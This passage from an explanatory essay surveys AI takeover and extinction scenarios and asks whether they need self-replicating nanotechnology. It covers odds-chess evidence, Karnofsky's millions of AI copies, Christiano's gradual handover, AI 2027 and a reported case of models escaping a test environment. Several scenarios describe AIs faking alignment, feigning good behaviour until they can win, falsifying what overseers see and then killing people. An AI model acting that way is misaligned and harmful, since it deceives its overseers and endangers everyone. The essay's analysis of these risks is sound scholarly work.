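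They cite Drexler's calculations, which they consider deliberately cautious, for the claim that self-copying factories could double in number every hour. At that rate, one factory would become almost 17 million in a day and about 280 trillion in two. They also cite a paper in which Freitas calculated that machines running on sunlight and air could multiply fast enough to black out the sky in less than three days, while consuming the whole biosphere.

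Yudkowsky and Soares are less definite about this in a footnote. Freitas had believed that the process could not go any faster, but he assumed the machines would carry heavy radiation shielding, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is unnecessary. Because his assumptions err in different directions, they now call the result a "middling estimate". They write that the real limit might be three hours or thirty days, but almost surely not three years.

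All these numbers describe machines that nobody has built, and the authors accept that an early smarter-than-human AI might not manage to build them. They still conclude that an AI with this technology and a lead of "mere months" could plausibly destroy every competitor, human or artificial. The estimate that so short a lead would be enough depends on nanotechnology or something equally fast, even if the claim that humanity would lose may not. A few months are enough if machines can cover the Earth in days. If the AI has to build factories at close to the usual industrial pace, a rival AI may catch up in those months, or a government may find out and intervene.

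Someone can doubt Drexler's machines and still accept the broader prediction of "some technology at least as powerful", but that prediction then rests mainly on the comparison with chess.

### Chess with missing pieces

Stockfish beats people when both sides start with the same pieces. An AI at the start of a takeover attempt would have hardly any, because people own the chips, the power stations and the weapons. Even a poor player wins with a large enough advantage, so the comparison with chess assumes that humanity's advantage is not that large.

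Chess players have long played "odds" games, in which the stronger player starts without some of their pieces. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tried this against Stockfish. titotal's Elo rating was around 1100, compared with about 2200 for a master, and the standard formula gave titotal less than a one-in-a-million chance on equal terms. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding bad mistakes and trading off pieces at every opportunity. Stockfish won about half the time without its two bishops. When it played without a rook, titotal needed about fifty games to win one.

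titotal concluded that a huge advantage in intelligence does not guarantee victory when the other side has enough resources. Another post, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, came to a similar view by arithmetic, estimating that a grandmaster should reliably crush AlphaZero (a famous chess AI made by DeepMind) if it started without its queen.

Stockfish, however, plays as though its opponent will always find the best reply, so it does little to set traps from a bad position. Volunteers working with Leela Chess Zero, another superhuman program, have since built versions for odds games. They began with a setting called "contempt", which makes the program play as though its opponent will make weaker moves. This was not enough to beat the grandmaster David Navara in March 2024, when Leela played without a knight, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs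 GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

The volunteers then trained new networks by having them play a piece down against programs that imitate human players. Each network trained on 100,000 to 500,000 games, according to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers. The networks learned to look for moves that people tend to miss. Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, played the improved version in December 2024 and lost.

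| Leela's handicap | Human opponents | Time per player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, March 2024, before the special training | Mostly a few minutes | Navara won 6, lost 2, drew 2 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Mostly a few minutes | Liang won 1, lost 6, drew 7 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Benjamin led 4–3 with one game left |
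| Rook | Grandmasters from the world's top 50, 2025 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 39, lost 9, drew 11 |
| Rook | Strong club players and masters, November 2025 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Leela won 18, lost 5, drew 8 |
| Queen, with the human giving up a knight | Masters and grandmasters, 2026 | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20–14 |

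Leela Chess Zero published the results at rook odds in *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and those of the queen-for-knight challenge in *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Benjamin's score comes from a forum thread started in January 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, also lost at rook odds, by 9.5 to 4.5. Kaufman reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

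This is real evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares. Experienced players misjudged how much extra material they needed to be safe, and the program overcame handicaps that looked decisive by learning what mistakes people make. It did not have to play the best chess to do this. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about computer chess, observes that keeping up the tension matters much more in odds games, and that the program often has to accept an even worse position to get a chance of winning.

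But Leela does much better when its opponents have little time to think. In Jerusalem, where games could last for hours, its results at rook odds corresponded to a rating of 2321, compared with 2909 in fast games. Kaufman, who is 78, generally loses at queen odds in fast games and generally wins in longer ones, so the prediction about grandmasters and queen odds may still be right for slow chess. In "AGI Ruin", self-copying machines make the conflict too fast for people to respond. Without those machines, people would have more time, and in chess, at least, more time helps the side with more pieces.

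Leela also had hundreds of thousands of practice games. An AI could rehearse parts of a takeover in simulation, but it could not practise the real thing, and a failed attempt would alert its opponents. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post that graphs results for thirteen handicaps, quotes researchers who make this point about AIs working under close supervision. Its author also suspects that the online statistics overstate Leela's strength, because people who keep winning move on to a harder handicap while people who keep losing play the same one again. The result from Jerusalem is more trustworthy because the players had prize money at stake and plenty of time. Leela still won most of those games, and nobody beat it with an accuracy score below 97%.

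The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how many chess pieces humanity's head start would be worth. titotal accepted that secrecy, new technology and betrayal all favour the cleverer side in a real conflict and have no equivalent in chess. MIRI likewise thinks that real life would be harder than chess for the weaker player, who cannot anticipate all the possible kinds of attack. But chess also leaves out some human advantages, since people could bomb an AI's computers and the AI might depend on them for electricity. Odds chess shows that skill can make up for a surprisingly large material disadvantage, but not for every disadvantage, and it can't show which kind an AI would face. Nanotechnology would reduce the disadvantage by giving an AI with almost no physical resources a quick and secret way to make more.

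### Intelligence and power

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for the law and security publication Lawfare, Kraus (2025) objects that "intelligence is not the same as power". Kraus sees each obstacle that Sable overcomes in the story as a place where people could make a takeover harder. Researchers could become alarmed when a model begins to think in a language they can't read. AI companies could guard their models better, biological laboratories could tighten security, and cheap AI systems could monitor expensive ones for signs of plotting.

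Kraus also doubts that a superintelligence would advance science as fast as the book supposes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it would rely on simulations, learn all it could from existing data, and design its technology with enough margin to work despite any remaining uncertainty. They say its first experiments would be aimed at building faster laboratories. Kraus grants that these methods could save a lot of time, but thinks microscopic self-copying factories might still be very difficult to build, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

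A superintelligence may also face opposition. By the time it exists, billions of other capable AI agents may be at work, and they and the humans may not want any one agent to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to steer those agents either, so the agents might cooperate with each other and leave humans out. Kraus thinks that making AI systems loyal enough to prevent this might be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and that it would not have to work perfectly.

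MIRI generally answers lists of obstacles by saying that a superintelligence could prepare many attacks at once and that "only one of them needs to work". This is a good answer if the attacks would fail for unrelated reasons, but a weaker one if a single precaution, such as reading the AI's thoughts, would expose all of them. Replacing nanotechnology with more familiar means makes the technology easier to believe in, but it also gives defenders more chances to interfere. Kraus's objection therefore has more force against Sable than against the AI in "AGI Ruin", which needs a few parcels and one unwitting helper. Sable needs three years, stolen computers, access to laboratories, a plague and a robot industry, and people could interfere at any of these stages.

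### The first critical try and the burning GPUs

The same trade-off affects two other passages in "AGI Ruin" where nanotechnology appears. One is about what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". Engineers normally learn from their failures, but he argues that the first failure with a dangerously intelligent AI will kill everyone, so its makers have to get its goals right before they have seen the real problem. His examples of a dangerous AI include one with permission to build a nanosystem and one that could get onto the internet and pay somebody to assemble it. But the list doesn't depend on nanotechnology, because it also includes an AI that could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself and one that could manipulate people as if they were machinery.

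Without nanotechnology, it is harder to defend the claim that everyone would die. If an AI can go from harmless to unstoppable in a single step, its makers get no second chance. If the best it can do is a plague or a robot uprising, a premature attempt might kill many people but leave survivors who know what they are dealing with. Kraus asks why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs strong enough to end the world. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that testing a weaker AI is like testing a Mars probe only on Earth. MIRI adds that an AI intent on taking over would behave well until it had a real opportunity. That answer doesn't depend on nanotechnology, but it requires an AI patient enough to wait and good enough at judging when it would win.

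The other passage is about what the makers of a well-behaved AI should do with it. Yudkowsky argues that they would have to carry out a "pivotal act", one very large task that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, using nanomachines to hunt them down. He does not recommend this, and says it mildly overestimates the power a pivotal act would need. He uses the example to show that an AI able to protect the world would also be able to destroy it, so a system too weak to be dangerous could not solve the problem.

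Without nanotechnology the task remains, but the example no longer shows how powerful an AI would have to be to perform it, or whether it requires an AI at all. Yudkowsky and Soares now propose to accomplish much of the task by treaty, with governments monitoring most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shutting down research that could lead to superintelligence. Yudkowsky had written in "AGI Ruin" that even a united decision to hold back would only provide more time, unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere on Earth.

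## The view that ordinary means would be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with something like nanotechnology, but their argument doesn't depend on it. Other writers who fear a takeover leave nanotechnology out and argue that AIs could use computers, money, robots, disease and familiar weapons. These writers differ mainly over how AIs would come to control enough of these.

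### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in June 2022, within days of "AGI Ruin", that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat all of humanity through sheer numbers. By "defeat" he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everybody. His argument did not rely on the usual story, which he described briefly, in which a superintelligence invents weapons that nobody can resist. He assumed that the AIs would want to defeat humanity and would cooperate, and asked only whether they could succeed.

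Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will have enough computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which counts computing in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic):

- Training the AI takes about 10³⁰ operations.
- Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second.
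- The computing that trained the AI could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
- A year lasts about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so 10¹⁶ seconds is roughly 300 million years.

The same computers could instead run 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more cheaply, so Karnofsky thought their numbers might soon reach billions.

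This is a 2022 estimate for an AI that arrives around 2036, and it is only as reliable as the two numbers used in the division. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be 30 million copies. Karnofsky's figure for the computing needed to run each copy was already a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, though he calculated that using her central figures for both training and running would give an even larger population. A commenter asked what would happen if the developer had spent nearly its whole budget on training. Karnofsky replied that once an AI had proved so valuable, somebody would surely pay as much again to use it.

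*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, gives a more recent figure. Kokotajlo, who argued with titotal about nanofactories in 2023, co-wrote it. By September 2027 in the scenario, a company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of its best AI, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million people. This is a twentieth of Karnofsky's figure, but it comes nine years earlier, and every copy is a better AI researcher than any human. Even so, the AIs speed up the company's progress in algorithms only about 50 times, because they have to wait for computers to run experiments on.

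Karnofsky compared the AIs to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He agreed that people's ability to switch off the computers would make things harder for the AIs, but doubted that it would stop so many of them.

Large numbers of AI copies can replace one part of what nanotechnology does in "AGI Ruin". The copies can earn money, make plans and do a great deal of research, but as software they can't repair a power station. Karnofsky expected people to fill this gap by putting AIs in charge of robots and weapons, because doing so would be profitable. His argument therefore needs no exotic invention, but it does need either a world that has already automated much of its physical work or people willing to do that work for the AIs.

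### Weapons people would recognise

Karnofsky's argument does not depend on superintelligence. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, assumes a vastly superhuman AI but gives it no strange weapons. This AI fights with drones, cyberweapons, engineered diseases and robots, all fairly straightforward advances on what people have now. The writer thinks nanotechnology is the wrong answer to give sceptics and expects humanity's defeat to be "downright boring". The Spanish, for example, conquered the Aztecs with sieges and battles, helped by gunpowder, steel and resistance to disease. By the writer's account, people have killed 80% of all chimpanzees in about a century without needing an atom bomb, even though killing them is illegal.

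In the story, an AI company relies on an AI adviser that it doesn't really understand. The adviser keeps supplying improvements while secretly breaking into rival projects and installing copies of itself in their best systems. It then persuades one company to build useful robots. Within a few years the United States, China and Russia all depend on robots for their economies and armies, perhaps because the AI has engineered a war that punishes any country slow to automate. Human experts still monitor everything, but the AI controls what they see on their screens. Stuxnet, the computer worm in the title, also gave false readings to technicians at Iran's Natanz nuclear site.

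The writer lists half a dozen ways in which such an AI could then kill people and treats the choice among them as largely unimportant. According to the post, "the hard part of killing humanity at this point is automating the economy", because an AI that killed its workers too soon would be left with an economy that no longer ran. A commenter thought this requirement was too strong, since the AI would need only computers, transport, mining and weapons, and could let farming and medicine collapse.

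The AI may use ordinary weapons, but it does so in unusual circumstances, where one AI or alliance of AIs secretly controls every leading laboratory and then almost every robot. Another commenter said that this conceded the argument to people who want to regulate dangerous equipment instead of intelligence itself. If humans kept real control of robot factories, armed drones and virus laboratories, or if some powerful AIs stayed loyal, the story could not reach its last step. The writer answers that a much cleverer AI would find a way past human institutions, and that people who doubt this are making the same kind of mistake as those who expected a machine to need some special magic to pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a person in conversation.

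A third commenter distinguished forecasting from "exploratory engineering", which works out what would be possible under certain assumptions, whether or not anyone expects them to hold. As exploratory engineering, the post is a good reply to people who cannot see how a computer program could hurt anybody, but it gives little idea of how likely the outcome is.

### Handing over control by degrees

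In 2019 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), had already described how people might give AIs that much control without any secret campaign. His essay *What failure looks like* starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can use AI to lower the number of reported crimes more easily than to reduce crime itself, and the number may end up falling because crimes are hidden. Companies can use AI to raise profits, and politicians can use it to persuade voters that their lives are improving.

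For a while people notice these failures and correct them. But as the world becomes more complicated, they need AI to make the corrections, and that AI also optimizes for something measurable. Some countries may try to slow this down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, so well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano called this scenario "going out with a whimper". There may never be a day when everyone agrees that humanity has lost control.

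The essay also describes a more violent ending. Training might produce some AIs that seek influence for its own sake, because such AIs would do well in training as a way to gain it. They would be useful and well behaved for as long as that helped them gain influence. Eventually society would depend so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many failed together, and good behaviour would then stop helping the AIs. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack might cause a few systems to misbehave, and the disruption would set off others. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and discover that their automated forces ignore it.

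Christiano's AIs abandon their instructions at about the same time because they all face the same change in incentives, so they need not have planned any of this together. He said the story assumes reasonably broad deployment of AI, which becomes less likely the faster the technology advances. With a very rapid advance, he expected something closer to the traditional picture of one AI taking its makers by surprise.

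In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host asked why a misaligned AI would be so much worse than a bad employee. Christiano thought the comparison was quite good, except that people would have delegated their work to a vast number of such employees and could no longer take it back.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) develop the gradual half of Christiano's account in their work on gradual disempowerment, but while Christiano worries most about institutions pursuing the wrong measurements, they worry that institutions will stop needing human workers and so stop serving human interests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegation alone is not enough for permanent disempowerment. People might keep the right to make important decisions, the ability to replace the systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement. An argument for permanent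 loss has to explain why all of these would fail. Christiano argues that anybody who tried to withdraw from the arrangement would lose to competitors who did not, which is plausible for companies but less certain for governments acting together.

### How "AI 2027" ends

*AI 2027* describes a gradual handover of control followed by a sudden attack. OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, has learned to look good to its supervisors without absorbing the goals they intended. It doesn't try to escape, because if it behaves well, the company will trust it to design its successor. The company's safety researchers find worrying signs but nothing conclusive, and the US government fears losing a race with China.

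*AI 2027* describes an ending in which the race continues and AI systems spend the next few years earning the trust of governments on both sides of it. That trust grows with each week that passes without any sign of treachery. By 2030 an AI called Consensus-1 has captured political institutions so thoroughly that few people would resist it. It spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then decides that the remaining humans are in its way. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through the world's major cities, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down survivors in bunkers and submarines.

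In "AGI Ruin", one kind of machine does all four jobs, but this story divides them. People trust the AI, so its preparations alarm no one. Factories replace human industry, and diseases and drones do the killing. The speed comes from AI research and from governments hurrying to keep up with each other. Takeover also comes well before extinction, so if the diseases were less deadly than the story supposes, an AI that already ran the factories and governments would still be in control.

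The takeover in *AI 2027* uses more ordinary means than airborne diamond machines, but the scenario still includes several other speculative technologies. For example, robots scan the brains of the dead and store copies for later study. The scenario's AIs are also far more capable than any human, and one could invent all these technologies within about three years.

### If weaker AIs get there first

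Christiano argued in 2022 that the nanotechnology question may never matter. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", he accepts that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky about the order of events. Christiano expects AI to improve gradually, so an AI able to build nanotechnology and overpower everyone with it would have slightly weaker predecessors. By the time it existed, those predecessors would have either killed people "in more boring ways" or radically advanced human research.

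He also thought it would be hard for AIs to hide how capable they were becoming, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things, and this training works against any system that holds back. Before an AI could develop molecular nanotechnology, people would already have seen AIs do something nearly as impressive.

If Christiano is right about timing, nanotechnology matters less, and people can stop arguing about diamondoid chemistry. But his argument doesn't make a takeover more likely, because only one of his two possibilities is a disaster. In the other, people have already benefited from far better research, which might include better defences and alignment methods.

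Someone can hold this view and still take nanotechnology seriously. In a later forum debate, a person running a company that hopes to build Drexler's kind of machines insisted that nobody could design them by thought alone, just as a billion years of thinking would not tell you how many fingers somebody was holding up behind their back. The opponent guessed that 10,000 brilliant people with a billion years to think, but practically no experiments, would have perhaps a 40% chance of success. But the opponent also considered Yudkowsky's arguments about nanotechnology mostly unimportant, because weaker AIs would have made humanity obsolete long before a mind capable of that much thinking existed.

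All this depends on AI improving fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps, and a big enough jump could produce an AI capable of inventing nanotechnology before weaker AIs had changed the world much. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident about that, but he still considers an abrupt coup quite possible. He also guesses that less than a year would separate a world where AI only does research from one where it controls armed robots everywhere, which would mean a short wait for an AI that needed robots.

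### Which routes recent accounts name

In September 2026, the general press took up the question of how AI might kill everyone, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and declared that the people building AI believed it could do so by the end of the decade. In *How AI Could Kill Us All*, an article for The Nation, Klare (2026) links the alarm to what AI systems had recently done. In July, for example, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models.

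Other writers list several possible routes, as in the Associated Press report *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), published by ABC News. The computer scientist Toby Walsh ranks five scenarios from least to most probable in Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarises Walsh's argument for Indian readers. The table compares the Associated Press's and Walsh's lists with four longer accounts from 2025 and 2026.

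| Account | Main routes | Is nanotechnology one of them? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, the Sable story | Stolen computers, an engineered virus, robots | Only after the takeover, shortly before the last people die |
| *AI 2027* | Trusted AIs, captured institutions, factories, then biological weapons and drones | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI replaces human work, and institutions stop serving people | No |
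| Sienicki and Sienicki | Failing infrastructure, cyberattacks, military escalation, biological or chemical misuse, economic disruption, misinformation, concentrated power, or several of these together | No |
| ABC News | Nuclear war, engineered disease, paperclip factories, misaligned AI | No |
| Information Age | Means we cannot imagine, paperclips, biological weapons, nuclear miscalculation, misinformation | No |

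Nanotechnology is a main route in only one of the six accounts, and there it arrives too late to decide who wins. Six accounts are too few to measure what researchers believe, and a journalist may leave nanotechnology out because it sounds far-fetched. But the table does show that people now routinely make the case for catastrophe without it.

Two of the lists may include nanotechnology under another name. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that is told to make paperclips and quickly turns all available matter into them, including people and planets. Ordinary factories could hardly do that so quickly. A machine that rearranges any material it finds into something else is very close to what Drexler proposed, so this example depends on such a technology even though nobody mentions it. Walsh ranked the scenario second from the bottom, objecting that a superintelligence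 might be unable to get planning permission.

Most of the other routes are weak in a different way, because they lead more obviously to disaster than to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki say that extinction needs its own argument, since people live in many places and conditions, and a writer has to explain why nobody would survive, adapt or rebuild. They give no probability for extinction and call their pathways possible classes of harm, not predictions. In many of these scenarios, people are also in charge. A report by the research organisation RAND, cited by the Associated Press, describes an attack with new pathogens that humans oversee and carry out. It also concluded that strict safeguards prevented AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present", though this might change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch.

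Scenarios that rely on familiar weapons have also been hard to make convincing. Coxon admitted after resigning that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told the Associated Press that the arguments were "sci-fi".

### Cooperation, deployment and resistance

James Fodor criticised essays by Karnofsky, Cotra and Yudkowsky for passing too quickly over practical difficulties. Fodor argued that adding researchers does not reliably speed up science. The number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but progress has not clearly accelerated. New machines also need factories, materials and repeated testing. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to full production, and an American aircraft carrier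 took about ten years to build and fit out.

Fodor also doubted that an AI could command people's loyalty through text and video. Great conquerors relied on personal presence, and an AI that used a human frontman would depend on that person. Governments could freeze its accounts if it relied on money. If it held territory, they could sanction it, as they have sanctioned Vladimir Putin, who has far more power than a new AI would.

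These objections do not depend on nanotechnology, so replacing it with robots and conventional weapons doesn't answer them. One commenter replied that a society of AIs would exchange ideas much faster than human scientists, and that people who know what they are doing finish much sooner than people who are still working it out. The commenter also pointed out that many rulers have governed through a figurehead, and expected AIs to learn persuasion by talking to millions of people, as chatbots have since done. The reply is weaker on construction than on persuasion and research, because Fodor's examples suggest that much of the delay in construction is not caused by a shortage of intelligence. Human-built robots and factories would spare an AI most of that delay, but only if people had already built them in large numbers.

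The stories also assume that AIs cooperate with each other. Karnofsky admitted that nobody knows whether they would, but thought it reasonably likely because developers make them all by similar methods. A commenter on the essay thought that even small differences between powerful AIs' goals might set them against each other, which could give people time to react. In *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, one AI secretly replaces or bribes its rivals. The objection applies least to Christiano's account, because his AIs only need to fail at the same time.

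Writers also disagree about whether people would let this happen. Walsh expects a great deal of opposition, with interest groups going to court and activists blocking bulldozers, much as people are already resisting new data centres. Jedlička raises a similar objection to the idea of gradual disempowerment. Karnofsky compared a takeover to a revolution, in which rebels wait quietly and then act together as soon as they see a chance, so warning signs do little good. A reader replied that revolutions divide people, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and would have reason to unite against it. Christiano, who in 2019 gave humanity about even odds of rising to a challenge of this size, became less confident after the response to COVID-19. He also worries that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one that frightens them into doing more.

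Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised a more specific objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He accepted the scenario's rapid progress for the sake of argument, but asked why only the attackers should benefit from it. By 2029 in the story, medicine has cured cancer and ageing. Buterin argued that such a civilisation should also be much better at defending itself against disease, so killing everyone with biological weapons is "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario describes. He drew the same conclusion about hacking and superhuman persuasion.

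Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. One reader there objected that a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people could name. This repeats the chess argument and may be correct, but a defender who uses it is no longer claiming that the familiar weapons would be enough.

A better answer to Buterin is that his defence requires powerful AIs that work for people, and by 2030 in the story there are none. Consensus-1 runs the factories and has captured the governments, so it would be the one building any new defences. Buterin's objection is much stronger against an AI that attacks early, while people still control most of the world's laboratories, computers and other AIs. Without nanotechnology, then, an AI probably has to win people's trust before it can safely attack them, and it may have to keep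 that trust for years.

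## The view that sudden extinction does need nanotechnology

Some readers think that the ending of "AGI Ruin", in which everybody dies within the same second and the AI carries on without them, depends on nanotechnology, even if other takeovers may not. An AI that has to keep people's trust for years cannot produce that ending. In the comments on titotal's post about diamondoid bacteria, one reader called the subject irrelevant to AI risk because an AI would prefer simple methods that work, such as conventional biotechnology. Another answered that nanotechnology was "a load bearing part" of the story in which an AI kills everyone with no warning and no visible preparation. An AI without self-copying factories would probably still need global supply chains and the people who run them, as faul_sname also argued. The reader who called nanotechnology load-bearing was questioning only this well-known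 story and did not conclude that humanity was safe.

### The argument in steps

The case has two parts. An AI that kills everyone must also replace the people who run its power stations, mines and chip factories, and of the routes that writers usually name, only self-copying molecular machines do both at once. Different writers have supplied different pieces of the argument, which fit together like this:

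1. An AI with long-term goals has a reason to survive, so it will not kill everyone unless it expects to keep running afterwards.
2. In a world like today's, AI systems cannot keep running for long without human workers.
3. The AI therefore needs machines that can do those workers' jobs, either before it attacks or very soon afterwards.
4. Building such machines by ordinary means takes large factories and a lot of time, so people would notice and could respond.
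5. Self-copying molecular machines could kill everyone and replace human industry while staying too small to notice. No other route that writers usually name could do this.
6. So an AI in a world like today's could not cause sudden extinction and survive it without nanotechnology, or something else with the same abilities.

The last few words are necessary because the argument rules out only known alternatives, not methods that nobody has thought of. It also depends a little on the definition of nanotechnology. The modified algae that Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 might serve the same purpose without any diamondoid, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to call them nanotechnology.

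The clearest statement of the whole argument is a LessWrong post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. Its criteria are that the AI's machinery can be hidden, kills quickly, doesn't depend on humans and can be built fast, which closely match the four jobs that nanotechnology does in "AGI Ruin". According to the post, people would see an ordinary robot industry and attack it before the AI had finished building it. An AI that still depended on the power grid would also have a weakness that its enemies lacked, because people can live without electricity. The post adds a fifth job for nanotechnology, since molecular machines might make much better computers than today's chips and so let the first AI pull ahead before its rivals caught up.

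The table shows how well the usual routes do the four jobs. The entries for nanotechnology assume the machines would work as Yudkowsky describes.

| Route | Does it kill everyone? | Does it come without warning? | Does it replace human industry? | Is it fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Doubtful. Isolated people might never catch it. | Partly. It could spread unnoticed, but people would see the first deaths. | No. A disease cannot run a power station. | Fairly. It needs weeks or months to spread. |
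| Nuclear war | Unlikely. People far from the targets could survive. | Partly. Missiles arrive quickly, but the AI must first control them or provoke a war. | No. It would destroy much of the industry that the AI needs. | Yes. The attack would take hours. |
| Drones and robots | Possibly. A large enough force could hunt for survivors. | No. People would see the factories, though they might not see a threat. | Yes, if the robots can also make chips and more robots. | Only after somebody has built them, which takes time. |
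| Slow economic displacement | Not directly. People might eventually be unable to afford food or land. | No. It happens in the open. | Yes. Companies replace their own workers. | No. It would probably take years or decades. |
| Nanotechnology | Yes. The machines enter every person's bloodstream. | Yes. They stay hidden until a timer runs out. | Yes. They build what the AI needs out of common elements. | Yes. Their numbers grow exponentially. |

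Only nanotechnology gets four clear yeses, partly because nobody has built it. We know a good deal about the limits of diseases and robots, but an imagined machine has whatever abilities its description gives it. The table therefore shows what the sudden extinction scenario requires, and is not evidence that any technology could meet those requirements.

An AI could also combine several routes. A disease could kill people while a robot industry did the necessary work, but this would be neither secret nor quick. The LessWrong post allows two possible exceptions. The first is a world that already has a robot in every home. The second is biotechnology that lets an AI program living things to carry out tasks, although the post treats this as a kind of nanotechnology and doubts that the AI itself could run on living matter. A commenter in another discussion was less doubtful that it could, since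 brains are living matter and they compute.

### Why killing the workers would be suicide

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, makes the first half of the argument when it writes that "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI [transformative AI]." It says a GPU lasts about five to seven years. Replacing one requires a complicated supply chain, in which a few companies in different parts of the world dominate each step. Much of these companies' knowledge is unwritten, and engineers learn it through apprenticeship and experience.

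A superintelligence might work all of this out for itself, but it could not be certain of its skills until it had tested them, and testing would make the AI easier to catch. AI Impacts points out that people would find it much easier to notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own power grid than to tell whether it was lying about its goals. Nimble robots would help, but the AI would still have to learn difficult skills, as people with good hands do.

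One commenter complained that the AI Impacts post lists obstacles without ever considering, from the AI's position, how to get round them. The criticism is fair, because a list of obstacles doesn't show that a determined and very clever planner would fail.

A forum post answering point 2 of "AGI Ruin" goes further, arguing that an AI's attempt at sudden extinction would fail even if its nanotechnology worked. In the writer's view, an AI could not safely use nuclear weapons, which would destroy the computers it runs on, or a super-smallpox, which would leave nobody to act for it in the physical world. Nanomachines would each be too small to run the AI, so they would need instructions from outside, and people would discover the factory before it could replace human industry. The writer expects an AI to do better by being useful, since people give more hardware to the AIs that help them most.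 The post's claim is stronger than the argument needs and also harder to defend.

The objection seems uncommon in public debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme popular with technologists. They sorted the reasoning about existential risk into 70 mechanisms, 38 of them optimistic. One of the optimistic mechanisms, "Non-robust AI cannot cause human extinction", came from a single speaker, while twelve speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity.

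The single speaker argues that AI systems cannot survive or reproduce without human infrastructure, and that superintelligence will arrive before that changes. If civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some people would live. The speaker also argues that exterminating the human species is extremely hard.

The catalogue does not name the speaker, but George Hotz, an engineer who founded the self-driving company Comma.ai, made nearly the same argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023. According to *Transcript for George Hotz*, he expected AI to destroy society as we know it without killing off the human species. He argued that a robot needs a chip factory to reproduce, unlike a bird, which can survive and breed in the wild. Fridman suggested that robots could go to a factory or a repair shop. Hotz answered that living things reproduce without any civilisation, and thought that a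 machine able to reproduce itself today would have to include most of society.

Nanotechnology is a proposal to fit that factory inside a machine the size of a bacterium. Hotz's conclusion is therefore reliable only if such a machine is impossible or is developed too late to help the first superintelligence.

This disagreement is mainly about the future. Few people dispute that AI systems need human workers today, and the question is whether AI will become superintelligent before it can do without them. Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists in the wider debate about existential risk, and found that about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements were over forecasts and claims about cause and effect, while about a fifth were over current facts.

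### Killing first and rebuilding later

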